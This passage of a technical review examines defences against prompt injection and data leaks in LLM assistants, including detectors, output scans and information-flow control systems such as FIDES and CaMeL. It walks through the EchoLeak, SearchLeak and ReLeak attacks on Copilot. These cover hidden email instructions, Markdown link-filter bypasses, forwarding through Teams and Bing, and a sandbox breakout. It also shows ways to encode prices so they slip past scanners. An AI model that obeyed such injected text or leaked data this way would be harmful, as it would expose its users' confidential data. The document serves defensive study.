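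The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some indirect support to giving the model a narrow task. The model often classified a page correctly even when text on that page had steered it while it was doing a user's task. But those injections were designed to redirect browsing agents, and an attacker who targeted the classifier might do better.

### LeakSealer

*LeakSealer* (Panebianco, Trovò and colleagues, 2025) uses a small conventional classifier, rather than a language model, to detect leaks. The system converts each question and its answer from past conversations into one embedding that represents their meaning, then groups similar pairs. A person labels a few representative examples from each group as safe or as a leak, and the system extends those labels to the rest of the group. It then trains the classifier on the labelled pairs and uses it to check new ones.

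To test it, they created 1,048 conversations in which an assistant retrieved invented emails, invoices, prescriptions and manuals, and labelled by hand whether each answer had leaked personal data. They trained on 80% of the conversations and tested on the other 210 or so. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that had actually leaked personal data.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
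| LeakSealer | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Ministral 8B as judge | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.31 | 0.91 |

The comparison favours LeakSealer because it learned from conversations in the same collection, while the other methods had at most a few examples. The invoices and prescriptions came from templates, so a random split can put near-copies in both the training and test sets. The competing models are also old now. The result is still good evidence that labelling a company's own conversations can help more than using a larger general model.

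LeakSealer is weaker evidence about the supplier example. Panebianco and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send questions to the assistant, whereas the hostile email reaches the assistant through retrieval. The buyer's question is innocent, and the buyer is allowed to see the prices in the answer, so the question and answer closely resemble a legitimate conversation apart from the link. LeakSealer also needs the finished answer, so it cannot keep any data from the model provider.

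### What a detector's verdict should be allowed to decide

There is a good case for running a detector even though it misses some attacks. Horizon-Labs caught most of the fixed attacks in two collections with almost no false alarms, and many real attackers will reuse text that has worked elsewhere. BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models. A separate detector can stop injections that the assistant's own model would recognise but follow anyway. It also makes attacks harder to write, because the text has to get past the detector and still steer the model.

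The argument against relying on a detector is that attackers choose the text and can revise it until it passes. A detector that catches 82% of a published set gives no assurance about an email revised in this way. In August 2025, the security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models have improved since then, but the adaptive results from October 2026 are still far from a guarantee.

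A company also cannot multiply the two error rates to estimate how many attacks will succeed unless the two failures are unrelated. If a detector misses 20% of attacks and the model follows 2%, the product is 0.4%, but the failures may well occur together. An injection worded like a normal request from a colleague could be both harder to detect and more likely to make the model comply. Ye and colleagues found that compliance rises sharply when a command resembles user text.

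A detector's alarm is therefore a good reason to drop a passage or send it to a person for review, but other rules should stay just as strict when there is no alarm. If the hostile email passes the detector, the gateway should treat a link containing the prices as it would without a detector.

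## Checking what leaves after the model has answered

If the hostile email gets past the injection detector and the model follows its instructions, the sender still doesn't get the prices until a program sends them to a server the sender can read. A company can check that request's contents or its destination. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, three disclosures about Microsoft 365 Copilot from 2025 and 2026, show in detail how such checks fail.

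### The routes out

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists images, links and tool calls among the ways to get data out that researchers have demonstrated. Later attacks on Copilot also used saved files and program code. A check works only if it applies to the program that sends the outgoing request.

| Exit route | How the prices would leave | What sends the request | Further action by the buyer |
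|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Inside the web address | The buyer's browser | One click |
| Image | Inside the picture's address | The buyer's browser | None |
| Search query | As search terms | The assistant's search tool | None |
| Other tool call | In a message or a public entry | The tool | None, unless the tool requires approval |
| Saved or shared file | In the text, or in an address inside the file | A server that processes the file, or a reader's program | None |
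| Code with network access | In any request the code makes | The machine that runs the code | None |

To display a picture, a browser requests it from the address in the answer. If the model has added 14.20 and 13.60 to the end of that address, the server can record the figures even if it has no picture to return. The buyer sees at most a broken image. Willison wrote in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that stealing data by putting it in a web address had already appeared in a dozen products.

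A search query goes to the search company, whose records an outsider normally can't read. Putting private data in the query may still break the rules of the company deploying the model, and the outsider can receive the data if the search tool then opens a page at an address the model wrote. Other tool calls can expose data more directly, as in Microsoft's example of an application that can write to public GitHub repositories.

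Microsoft also describes covert channels, in which an outsider learns something from whether the assistant used a tool. Each signal carries only a yes or no, but eleven of them can convey any price up to 20.47.

### Why a scan of the output misses data

An output scan runs a data classifier over the answer or the outgoing request. Prices appear in their usual form in a file an employee wrote, but an outsider attacking the system can ask for them in any form the model can produce. The table shows what happens to one price if the scan searches for the exact figure.

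| Form of the price | Text in the outgoing request | Search for 14.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14.20 | Match |
| Paraphrased | just over fourteen, up 4.4% | Miss |
| Translated into German words | vierzehn Euro zwanzig | Miss |
| Encoded in Base64, a standard way to write data as plain characters | MTQuMjA= | Match only after decoding |
| Each digit raised by one | 25.31 | Miss |
| Split between two requests | 14 and 20 | Miss |

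A better scanner can close some of these gaps by decoding Base64 and using a language model, which can often recognise a paraphrase or a translation. But the outsider can always invent another code, and 25.31 looks just like an ordinary price. A scanner that also read the email might work out the code, but instructions in the email could then influence the scanner.

Splitting is harder to counter because each piece is harmless on its own. The scanner would have to store earlier requests and try combinations of them, and numbers such as 14 and 20 are so common that most matches would be false alarms. The model could also leak the price without writing a figure. If the email supplied ten picture addresses, one for each digit, the order in which the browser requested them could reveal the price, even though none of the addresses would contain company data.

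This argument is based on how scanners work, so it gives no miss rate. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *EchoLeak*, where a table compares defences with the steps of the EchoLeak attack. They expect monitoring for personal data and web addresses to fail against automatic theft, and they expect address lists, strict browser policies and human approval to stop it. Their table is also based on reasoning, as they ran no experiments.

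Under a destination rule, the gateway removes any link to the outsider's server if that server is not on the list, whether the link contains 14.20, 25.31 or no figure from the price table. Microsoft calls this kind of defence deterministic because it can guarantee that a particular attack fails even when the model misbehaves, and calls detectors probabilistic because they only make an attack less likely to succeed.

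However, the guarantee covers only the routes on which a program enforces the list, and it fails if a listed server forwards the request to an unlisted one.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) needed one email to an employee, who did not have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve the email and follow its instructions. The email had sections on several office topics so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions.

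*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the research team Aim Labs got past a series of safeguards. The injection detector missed their email because its instructions were worded as requests to the recipient and never mentioned an AI system.

Copilot's link filter was supposed to remove outside links from its answers. Copilot writes these in Markdown, a simple text format that has more than one way to write a link. The filter recognised the usual form but missed one that puts the address on a separate line, for both links and images.

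The next safeguard was a content security policy, a list of the addresses the browser may load images from. The list left out the attacker's server but included addresses belonging to Teams, Microsoft's chat service. One of these would fetch any outside address named in the request, so the browser sent the data to Teams, which sent it on to the attacker's server.

The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer gave the employee no clue to the source. The common advice to check an answer's citations for anything unexpected doesn't work against this.

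Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began repairs in April and finished them on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. They report that Microsoft also began stripping images and links in the overlooked format from incoming outside content. Ravia believes no setting available to customers at the time could have prevented the attack. The rule that excludes outside senders, which would have kept such an email away from Copilot, became available to customers as a preview a year later.

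Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Aim Security, which Aim Labs was part of, gave the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

### SearchLeak

In SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), the hostile instructions were in a link that an employee had to click. The link opened Microsoft's genuine Copilot search page, and its address included a search query that Copilot treated as the employee's own. A filter on retrieved passages would have missed the instructions because they were not in retrieved text, so this attack is mainly evidence about how data leaves the system.

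*SearchLeak* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes a demonstration in which Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and put an email's subject line into the address of an image. A subject line alone can be valuable because some services put login codes there.

The first check to fail was a clean-up step that made the browser display any image command as plain text. Microsoft applied it only after Copilot had finished writing. Because Copilot streams its answers, the browser had already requested the image, and sent the data with that request, before the clean-up correctly turned the command into text.

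The image policy failed next, for much the same reason as in EchoLeak. It allowed requests to Bing, whose search-by-image feature fetches a picture from the address given in the request. The browser sent the email's title to Bing, and Bing passed it on to the attacker's server.

Microsoft published its advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June 2026, eleven days before Varonis published the details. The advisory rates the flaw critical, with a score of 6.5, lists it as not exploited, and states that Microsoft had fully mitigated it without any action by customers. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributes the moderate score to the click the attack required.

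The advisory does not explain what Microsoft changed. Varonis recommends cleaning output before the browser displays it, and reviewing any permitted domain that fetches user-supplied addresses.

### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more attacks on Copilot. Cato AI Labs, formerly Aim Labs, found them and reported them to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August. Like EchoLeak, each began with an email that the employee did not have to open, and Microsoft's injection defences stopped none of them.

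One attack (CVE-2026-124115) again used an image and Bing. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* on the Russian site SecurityLab, compares its route with SearchLeak's but notes that it needed no click. The advisory had described SearchLeak as fully mitigated by 4 June, so either the fix left a similar route through Bing open or a later change opened one. Microsoft fixed the new flaw on 15 November.

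In another attack (CVE-2026-124132), Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with confidential data in its address. Microsoft's servers process files in OneDrive and SharePoint in the background, and in Cato's tests they sent the data out one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. A browser's image policy cannot block this, because the browser does not send the request. A check would have had to cover either the addresses inside the file before Copilot saved it or the server's outgoing requests. Microsoft fixed this flaw on 11 November.

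The remaining attack (CVE-2026-78501) used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python programs in an isolated environment called a sandbox. According to Antipov, Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves these sandboxes. The researchers broke the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 17 September. A review raised its severity score from 7.4 to 8.6. Agents that customers build in Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

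Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that Microsoft made all three fixes on its own servers and that customers had nothing to install. Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published.

None of the three disclosures involves known exploitation, which is reassuring, but customers would have had trouble detecting such a theft themselves. In the image attacks, an employee's browser contacted only Teams or Bing, which is ordinary traffic. In the file and code attacks, the data left from Microsoft's machines. Microsoft is much better placed than its customers to look for evidence of earlier attacks.

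Cato's researchers also directed AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Attackers can use the same method, so the patience needed to find a route gives less protection than it once did.

### Permitted addresses that forward requests

EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak's image attack all exploited the same mistake. The browser checked the address it was about to contact, which belonged to Microsoft. Microsoft's server then made a second request, which the browser's policy does not cover. This flaw, called server-side request forgery, was familiar in websites long before language models. Prompt injection gives an outsider a new way to trigger it, because the injected text makes the model write the first request.

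The image policy Ravia published had 29 different entries. Eleven were wildcards, which admit every address ending in a given name. The SharePoint wildcard, for instance, admitted every SharePoint customer's sites, and an attacker can become a customer. Aim Labs found a forwarding service on SharePoint too, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

The same list included a wildcard for Bing, the domain that SearchLeak exploited a year later. In July 2025, Microsoft wrote that it fixes each reported flaw and also looks for variants. It had blocked an earlier image attack in this way after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported it. The review after EchoLeak evidently missed Bing or did not lead to an effective fix. Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products, but the return of the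 same error supports its criticism.

Reddy and Gujral recommend permitting only the addresses an assistant needs, without wildcards. That would have blocked strangers' SharePoint sites but not necessarily EchoLeak. If Copilot needed the Teams server for another purpose, an exact entry for that server would also have allowed the forwarding request. So the entry also has to specify which service on the server the assistant may use.

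A company can test each permitted address on its list by sending it a request that names a server the company controls. If that server receives a call, the address forwards requests, and the company should remove it from the list or block the forwarding feature. The company needs to repeat the test because the owner of a permitted site can add such a feature at any time.

A permitted destination must also be one that outsiders can't read. A rule that allows everything on GitHub, for example, lets an assistant publish the prices in a public repository without any forwarding.

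### The order in which to add controls

Automatic loading should be the first thing to disable, because it lets data out even when the employee makes no mistake. The assistant can show a picture's description instead of fetching the picture. Previews and the servers that process generated files must not load content automatically either, or data will leave as it did in ReLeak's file attack.

Employees no longer see logos, product photographs and charts stored on other sites, and a generated document may have gaps where linked pictures should be. This matters little when the question is about a contract.

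A company that needs pictures can use what Reddy and Gujral call a signed media proxy. The company's server fetches approved pictures itself and gives each address a short-lived signature that only the server can produce. If the model adds a price to the address, the signature no longer matches and the server rejects the request.

Once automatic loading is off, the company can restrict links, tools and code to exact destinations. In the supplier example, the gateway would allow a link to the company's contract library but block the one to the hostile sender's server. It should remove the blocked address entirely, because a buyer might copy it into a browser even if it isn't clickable.

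This inconveniences employees more, because links to the real supplier's website also stop working until somebody approves the site. A purchasing department with hundreds of suppliers will keep asking for additions, and each one needs the forwarding test. If approval takes a week, employees will find other ways to get the page.

Tools need the same treatment. An organisation can limit an email tool to colleagues' addresses and bar a search tool from opening web addresses that the model composed. It can also run code without a network connection, although the code then can't download a current exchange rate or a missing software library. GitHub (2026) offers similar controls for GitHub Copilot, its separate assistant for programmers, letting an organisation limit which networks the assistant's commands may reach and prevent developers from weakening those limits. ReLeak's code attack is a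 reason to test such a sandbox from the inside before relying on it.

The assistant can require the employee's confirmation before sending data to a useful destination that will never be on a list of approved destinations, such as a new supplier's email address. Microsoft gives the example of Copilot in Outlook, which drafts a message that the employee must approve and send. The confirmation should show the full destination and everything that will be sent, because showing only the website's name would hide any data, such as prices, in the rest of the URL.

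Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* describes asking the user to verify risky actions as the last line of defence. This is a weak defence for the buyer because the hostile sender's address looks much like the real supplier's and 25.31 looks like a harmless number. Confirmation also interrupts work. If employees are asked several times a day, they will probably start approving without reading, so the assistant should ask only about new recipients and transfers that could do serious harm. For a generated file, the assistant has to ask before saving it, since ReLeak's file attack needed no further action from anyone.

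A content scan is the least important check, although it can run before the confirmation so that the employee sees what it found. It catches accidental leaks, such as a draft to the real supplier that includes another supplier's prices, and deliberate leaks in which the attacker has not disguised the data. It has to run after the gateway replaces any surrogates with the original values.

Reddy and Gujral also suggest flagging long, random-looking strings, which may be encoded data. This check would miss a four-digit price, which is too short to stand out, and could flag the many legitimate links that contain random document numbers.

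Scanning delays employees' answers, and false alarms block some of them. Microsoft's guidance lists both among the drawbacks of layered defences, along with maintenance. A company can limit the delays and blocked answers by scanning only what is about to leave for an approved outside destination. The buyer can then read the prices on screen without setting off an alarm, and a false alarm holds up one message instead of the whole answer.

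## Enforcing the rule by where text came from

A scan for 14.20 misses 25.31 because it examines only the outgoing text. Information-flow control tracks which sources went into that text. It labels data, carries the labels through processing and checks them wherever data can leave. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning published the underlying mathematics in 1976, and several research groups have recently applied it to assistants built on language models.

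### Two labels for every segment

Each segment of a prompt gets a confidentiality label, which states who may read it, and a trust label, which states whether an outsider could have written it. An output takes the most confidential and the least trusted label among its inputs. Suppose C ranks confidentiality from 0 for public data upwards, and T is 1 for trusted text and 0 for untrusted text. For an output with n inputs:

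C(output) = max(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ)

T(output) = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

The formula counts every input as having affected the output, although part of the prompt often has no effect on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls precise label tracking through a model an open problem, and says that for now a system can only treat the output as carrying all the input labels.

A single ranking does not suit the supplier example, because the price file is for purchasing staff and the salary note is for personnel staff. Neither is simply more confidential than the other. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use sets of permitted readers instead. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. With R for the set of readers, the confidentiality formula becomes:

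R(output) = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft check these labels against two rules before a tool runs. The reader rule allows data to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The trust rule allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it and all its details came from trusted text. The reader rule alone doesn't stop an injection from steering the assistant, but it limits where the data can go.

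### The supplier question with labels

The labels for the buyer's question follow from the permitted destinations set out earlier.

| Segment | Permitted readers | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's question | The buyer, the model provider | 1 |
| Price file | Purchasing staff, including the buyer | 1 |
| Salary note | Personnel staff | 1 |
| Hostile email | The buyer, the model provider | 0 |

Nobody is permitted to read all four segments, so nobody may read an answer based on all of them. The application can avoid this by dropping the salary note at retrieval, since the buyer may not read it. The buyer is the only person permitted to read all three of the other segments, and the lowest trust value is 0, so anything the model writes from this prompt is untrusted text that only the buyer may read.

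| Route | Recipient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer on the buyer's screen | The buyer | Allowed |
| Link or image on the hostile sender's server | The sender | Blocked |
| Web search | The search company | Blocked |
| Message to a purchasing colleague | The colleague | Blocked, because the email was only for the buyer |
| Reminder in the buyer's calendar | The buyer | Blocked by the trust rule |
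| The prompt itself | The model provider | Blocked until the gateway replaces the prices |

These results depend on the labels, so no classifier has to read the email or the prices. The label stays the same whether the model writes the price as 25.31, in German words or in Base64. Rewording the email doesn't help an attacker, because its trust label depends on where it came from.

The last row shows that the same labels can prevent the provider leak. If the gateway replaces the real prices with surrogates, the company's rule allows the file to go to the provider. The sets then have the buyer and the provider in common, so the gateway can send the prompt.

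The table also shows that the method blocks legitimate actions. The buyer can't forward the answer to a colleague who is entitled to see the prices, and the assistant can't set a harmless reminder.

To stop the hostile link, the check has to treat each address in the answer as a separate way for data to leave. By default, Costa and colleagues check labels only before tool calls, and treat the answer to the user and the call to the model as harmless. That default would let the hostile link reach the buyer's screen and the prices reach the provider. They note that a system can run the check earlier where this matters. *SPA* (2026), a design for assistants that keep data between questions, applies the same rule to each item it displays as to a tool's inputs.

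### FIDES and CaMeL

In a simple version of this scheme, the whole conversation becomes untrusted as soon as the model reads one outside email, and the trust rule then blocks every later action with consequences. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, postpones this by hiding untrusted text from the planner, the model that chooses which tools to call. It stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading the contents. FIDES builds on Willison's 2023 proposal.

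Suppose an employee asks FIDES to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if there is one. To find out whether there is a request, the planner queries a second, isolated model that has no tools, and restricts the reply to yes or no. If the reply is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading. An attacker who controls an email can falsify the yes or no, or the meeting details, but can't give the planner an instruction. The company's policy determines whether one untrusted bit may trigger an action.

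Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated agent tasks that Liu also used. With GPT-4o and no label checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either.

The benchmark's scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with checks on. The researchers inspected these by hand and reclassified them. Their reasons for such corrections included that the checks had blocked the attack, or that the attack had changed only the text of an answer. The second reason matters here because the hostile email only needs to add a link to the answer.

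The labels were also unusually good, because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This tests the enforcement without interference from labeling errors, but a company has no list of the fields that attackers will use.

The protection reduced the number of tasks the agents completed. The table gives the percentages for GPT-4o when nobody was attacking.

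| Task group | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Many of the banking tasks failed because the trust rule is meant to block them. A task might, for example, ask the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it. Others failed because GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or read untrusted text it didn't need. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised the travel result for FIDES from 41% to 68%. Current models would probably do better still, but no model can complete a task that the rule forbids.

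Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, is stricter about planning. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how one model writes a complete plan from the user's request, while a second model with no access to tools processes the untrusted data. A custom interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call. For the buyer, the plan might be to find the contract, extract its renewal date, and compare two columns of prices. Because the plan is written before the email is read, the email can't add a web search to it, though it could still supply a false renewal date.

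The same source reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and kept task performance comparable. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites the FIDES and CaMeL papers for a loss of up to 30% in completed tasks. It also points out that a CaMeL plan can't depend on what a tool returns, whereas a FIDES planner can read a variable and then work under tighter restrictions. CaMeL should therefore suit a price comparison with fixed steps better than a request to deal with whatever is in the inbox.

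The interpreter is another possible weak point. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends a language designed for security instead, because Python's exceptions and its ability to inspect and alter running code make information flow harder to control.

### Leaks through the choice of action

FIDES tracks data that moves from one place to another, but it doesn't cover covert channels, such as whether the assistant used a tool. Suppose the hostile email tells the assistant to look up the weather if the price is above 14 and to do nothing otherwise. The lookup doesn't contain the price, but anyone who can see whether it happened learns whether the price is above 14.

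*SPA* closes this gap by giving each step the label of the condition that triggered it, as well as the labels of its inputs. In the example, the weather search would inherit the price's label, so the gateway would block it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of such systems, also tracks these leaks. It warns that ignoring them weakens the guarantee most where text can serve as both data and instruction, which is normally the case in a language model.

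Costa and colleagues deliberately left out this protection because they thought it would effectively ban nearly every publicly visible action once the assistant had read anything confidential. Leaving it out is reasonable for an assistant whose tools an outsider can't observe, but riskier for one that fetches web pages from servers an attacker may run.

### Labels that spread until everything is restricted

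Every document the model reads can make the labels on its output more restrictive, but never less. After a long conversation, nearly everything may be labeled as untrusted and off-limits to all readers. Security researchers call this label creep, and it is the main practical objection to the method.

One response is to give the model less to read. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the conversation into regions and uses a screening model to choose those that the next step needs. It combines the labels of only the chosen regions, then removes from the prompt any region whose label is stricter than the combined label. The combined label therefore covers all the text left in the prompt.

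For the buyer's question, the screening model might choose the price file and ignore the email. The combined label is then trusted, and the system removes the untrusted email, so the model never reads the email's instructions. If the screening model wrongly chooses the email, the label becomes untrusted and the system asks the buyer to confirm any restricted tool call. If it wrongly ignores the price file, the answer may lack the comparison. These mistakes reduce convenience or accuracy, but neither removes a label from data that the model has used.

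On 629 attack cases from AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policies, and the agent completed about 2% fewer tasks while under attack. One version of the screening component was right only 81% of the time in a separate test, so it matters that the design tolerates mistakes. Zhong and colleagues consider only attacks that cause harm through tool calls, so a hostile link in an answer would again need its own check.

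Another approach is to let the model read everything and estimate afterwards which inputs influenced the output. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this from the model's attention to each input. Because a model can attend heavily to a passage without using it, Sightline learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate use.

An older method, *GIF* (2026), estimates how much a small change to an input would alter the output. That signal is weaker when the model's output is very confident. Xu and colleagues tested how well each method ranked used inputs above unused ones for the most confident outputs. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, Sightline scored 91 to 96 and the better version of GIF scored 63 to 75.

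A company can set the share of real influences that Sightline may miss. With that share set to 1%, Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels on calls from open-source programs, depending on the model. But only 12% to 14% of the inputs in that collection had no effect on the output, so this amounts to perhaps 5% to 9% of all labels. The benefit should be larger in long agent conversations, where unused text accumulates.

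The researchers also tested Sightline on an agent under attack, with the permitted miss rate set to 5%. It removed half of the unnecessary labels, and the trust rule still blocked all 34 tool calls that carried out an attack. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the 34 calls were independent, the result would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 8%.

Sightline's mistakes are more dangerous than RTBAS's. If it wrongly classifies the prices as not having reached the output, the output loses its confidentiality label after the model has used the prices. The permitted miss rate is also an average, and holds only if the company's traffic resembles the data used to set it. An attacker who can choose the text has good reason to make it unlike that data. Xu and colleagues also prove that an input can determine the output while receiving very little attention. For the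 most valuable data, it is safer to keep every label and accept the label creep.

### Labels in databases and saved files

Much of what an assistant retrieves comes from databases, where a label can apply to a single row. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) proposes data flow control, in which the database enforces rules about the rows that contributed to a result. In one example, a merchant writes a product description that contains an instruction to delete a table. Each row is marked if it has passed a cleaning step, and text from users starts unmarked. The database drops any result that depends on an unmarked row, so the assistant never reads the description.

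The database can also enforce rules that labels on single documents can't express. For example, it could withhold a statistic based on fewer than three people, which would stop an average salary from revealing one person's pay.

Summers and colleagues measured their method's speed, not its resistance to attacks. On a standard set of database queries, the method added almost no delay in most cases, because it rewrites the query instead of recording the full origin of every result. The test used a simple rule about how many rows contributed to a result.

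The attack on Bunq shows how much this kind of rule depends on the cleaning step. The rule could have kept the malicious payment description from the assistant. But if nothing had cleaned the descriptions, it would have hidden every payment containing outside text, leaving the customer with a nearly empty list. If the bank used an injection detector for cleaning, an attack that fooled the detector would be marked as clean and reach the assistant. It would be better to label the description separately from the amount and date, so that the assistant could list the payments without reading the descriptions.

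Labels also have to persist when an assistant saves its work. Zhong and colleagues describe an assistant that loses a label by sending a private text to its own user, then reading the sent messages through a tool that marks its results as public. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line environment for AI agents, stores a label with each file and reapplies it when a later command reads the file, even in a new session. A stored trust label would close the gap left by Purview's inherited labels, because a Word summary of the hostile email would stay marked as untrusted.

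### Signatures and fences

Some systems attach a cryptographic signature to each part of a prompt. The signature shows which program signed the text and that the text hasn't changed since. It doesn't limit what the model does after reading the text, so a separate mechanism has to enforce the rule.

In *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025), the application wraps each segment of the prompt in a pair of tags, called a fence, that state whether the content is trusted and include a signature. A gateway checks the signatures and rejects the whole prompt if any is invalid. An outsider can't end the untrusted section early and open a false trusted one, because that would require the company's signing key. The checks add about 2 milliseconds per request.

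The model then has to handle text according to its fence. Current models have not been trained on these fences, so Peh adds written rules, such as never to follow instructions inside an untrusted fence. In a test on restaurant reviews with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, planted text told the model to output a rating of 100. The attack succeeded in 260 of 300 attempts on ordinary prompts and in none of 300 with fences and written rules.

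The signatures may have contributed nothing to this striking drop. Peh did not test the same written rules with unsigned tags, and the rules alone might have produced the same result. Peh tested the signatures with only one forged fence, which the gateway rejected. The 300 attempts also covered only one task and one style of attack, and no attacker revised the text after a failure.

Signed origins would be more useful to a program that enforces labels. If the gateway received the hostile email with a valid signature and an "untrusted" mark, it could apply the reader and trust rules no matter how the model behaved.

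### A claim of 100% detection

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) places the check outside the model. When an agent derives a new instruction from an earlier one, the new instruction includes the signatures of its parent and of the user's original request. It can do only what the parent, the tool and the organisation all allow, and a ban at any level applies to everything derived from that level. The system also signs each addition to the agent's stored history and links it to the previous entry, so later changes can be detected. A program checks all this before each tool call and refuses the call if a check fails.

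The paper claims 100% detection with no false alarms across six attack categories that it calls exhaustive. It shows one representative attack for each category but does not state how many attacks or harmless requests the test included. It defers the full evaluation to appendices promised "upon acceptance".

If the test consisted of those six attacks, it provides very little evidence about the detection rate. A system that caught only 61% of attacks would still catch all six about one time in twenty. A claim of no false alarms is even less informative without the number of harmless requests tested.

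The examples also follow the design closely, with a fabricated history entry to test the linked history and an old request to test the sequence numbers. For attacks that reword a forbidden request, the system relies on a model that scores how far an instruction has drifted from the user's original request. One table in the paper classes this layer as advisory, but another lists the protection against such attacks as cryptographic.

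One of the paper's examples appears to be wrong. The paper says that a ban on the pattern \*credential\* stops the agent from reading a file called cred.txt, but under the usual wildcard rules, that pattern matches only names that contain "credential" in full. The system would still refuse the file if it were not on the list of permitted resources.

The mathematical results are sounder than the test. Because permissions can only shrink, an agent can't gain new ones by chaining tools. This offers limited help against the hostile email, because the attack uses permissions that the buyer's assistant already has. The linked history is intact, since the search step did retrieve the email. If the policy lets the assistant read prices and open web pages, the prices can leak even though every signature is valid. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their system doesn't prevent misuse of legitimate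 permissions, and call writing complete policies its biggest limitation.

### Source labels that are wrong

Information-flow control enforces whatever labels it receives, including wrong ones. If software labels the salary note using its folder's permissions, and the whole company can open that folder, the note is marked as readable by all staff and stays in the buyer's prompt. A rule based on the sender would also mark a forwarded supplier email as trusted. A signature would confirm only that the company's software applied the label, not that the label is correct.

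FIDES by default treats the user's own message as trusted and public, and either label can be wrong. In SearchLeak, the query that Copilot treated as the employee's own came from an attacker's link, so this default would have labeled it fully trusted. If an employee pasted a customer list into a question, the list would count as public, and the reader rule would allow it to be sent out.

A cautious default is to treat every unlabeled item as both confidential and untrusted. A company can also label text by how it arrived, so that anything from a web page, an incoming email or a link starts as untrusted and stays untrusted after somebody forwards or saves it. With these defaults, as with an allow list, most mistakes would make the assistant less useful rather than let data out.

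Costa and colleagues mention that a system might relabel a document from untrusted to trusted after an injection classifier has passed it, though they warn that this would dilute the guarantee. The classifier will miss some injections, so an attacker could again succeed by rewording the text. A wrong rule about sources fails the same way however the text is worded, so the company can find it by sending a marked test message through every route and checking the label it receives.

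### Lost tasks and human approval

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison overstates how much labels reduce an agent's usefulness. In a benchmark, an unprotected agent can send money and messages freely, but many real assistants ask a person for approval before each consequential action. Labels can reduce the number of these requests, because the system needs to ask only when an action breaks a rule.

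They tested this on AgentDojo with o3-mini. The table gives the total number of approvals in successful tasks and the share of tasks that each agent completed without any. PRUDENTIA, their own extension of FIDES, has a planner that can take the labels and rules into account when choosing its steps.

| Agent | Approvals | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
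| Asks only when a label rule fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

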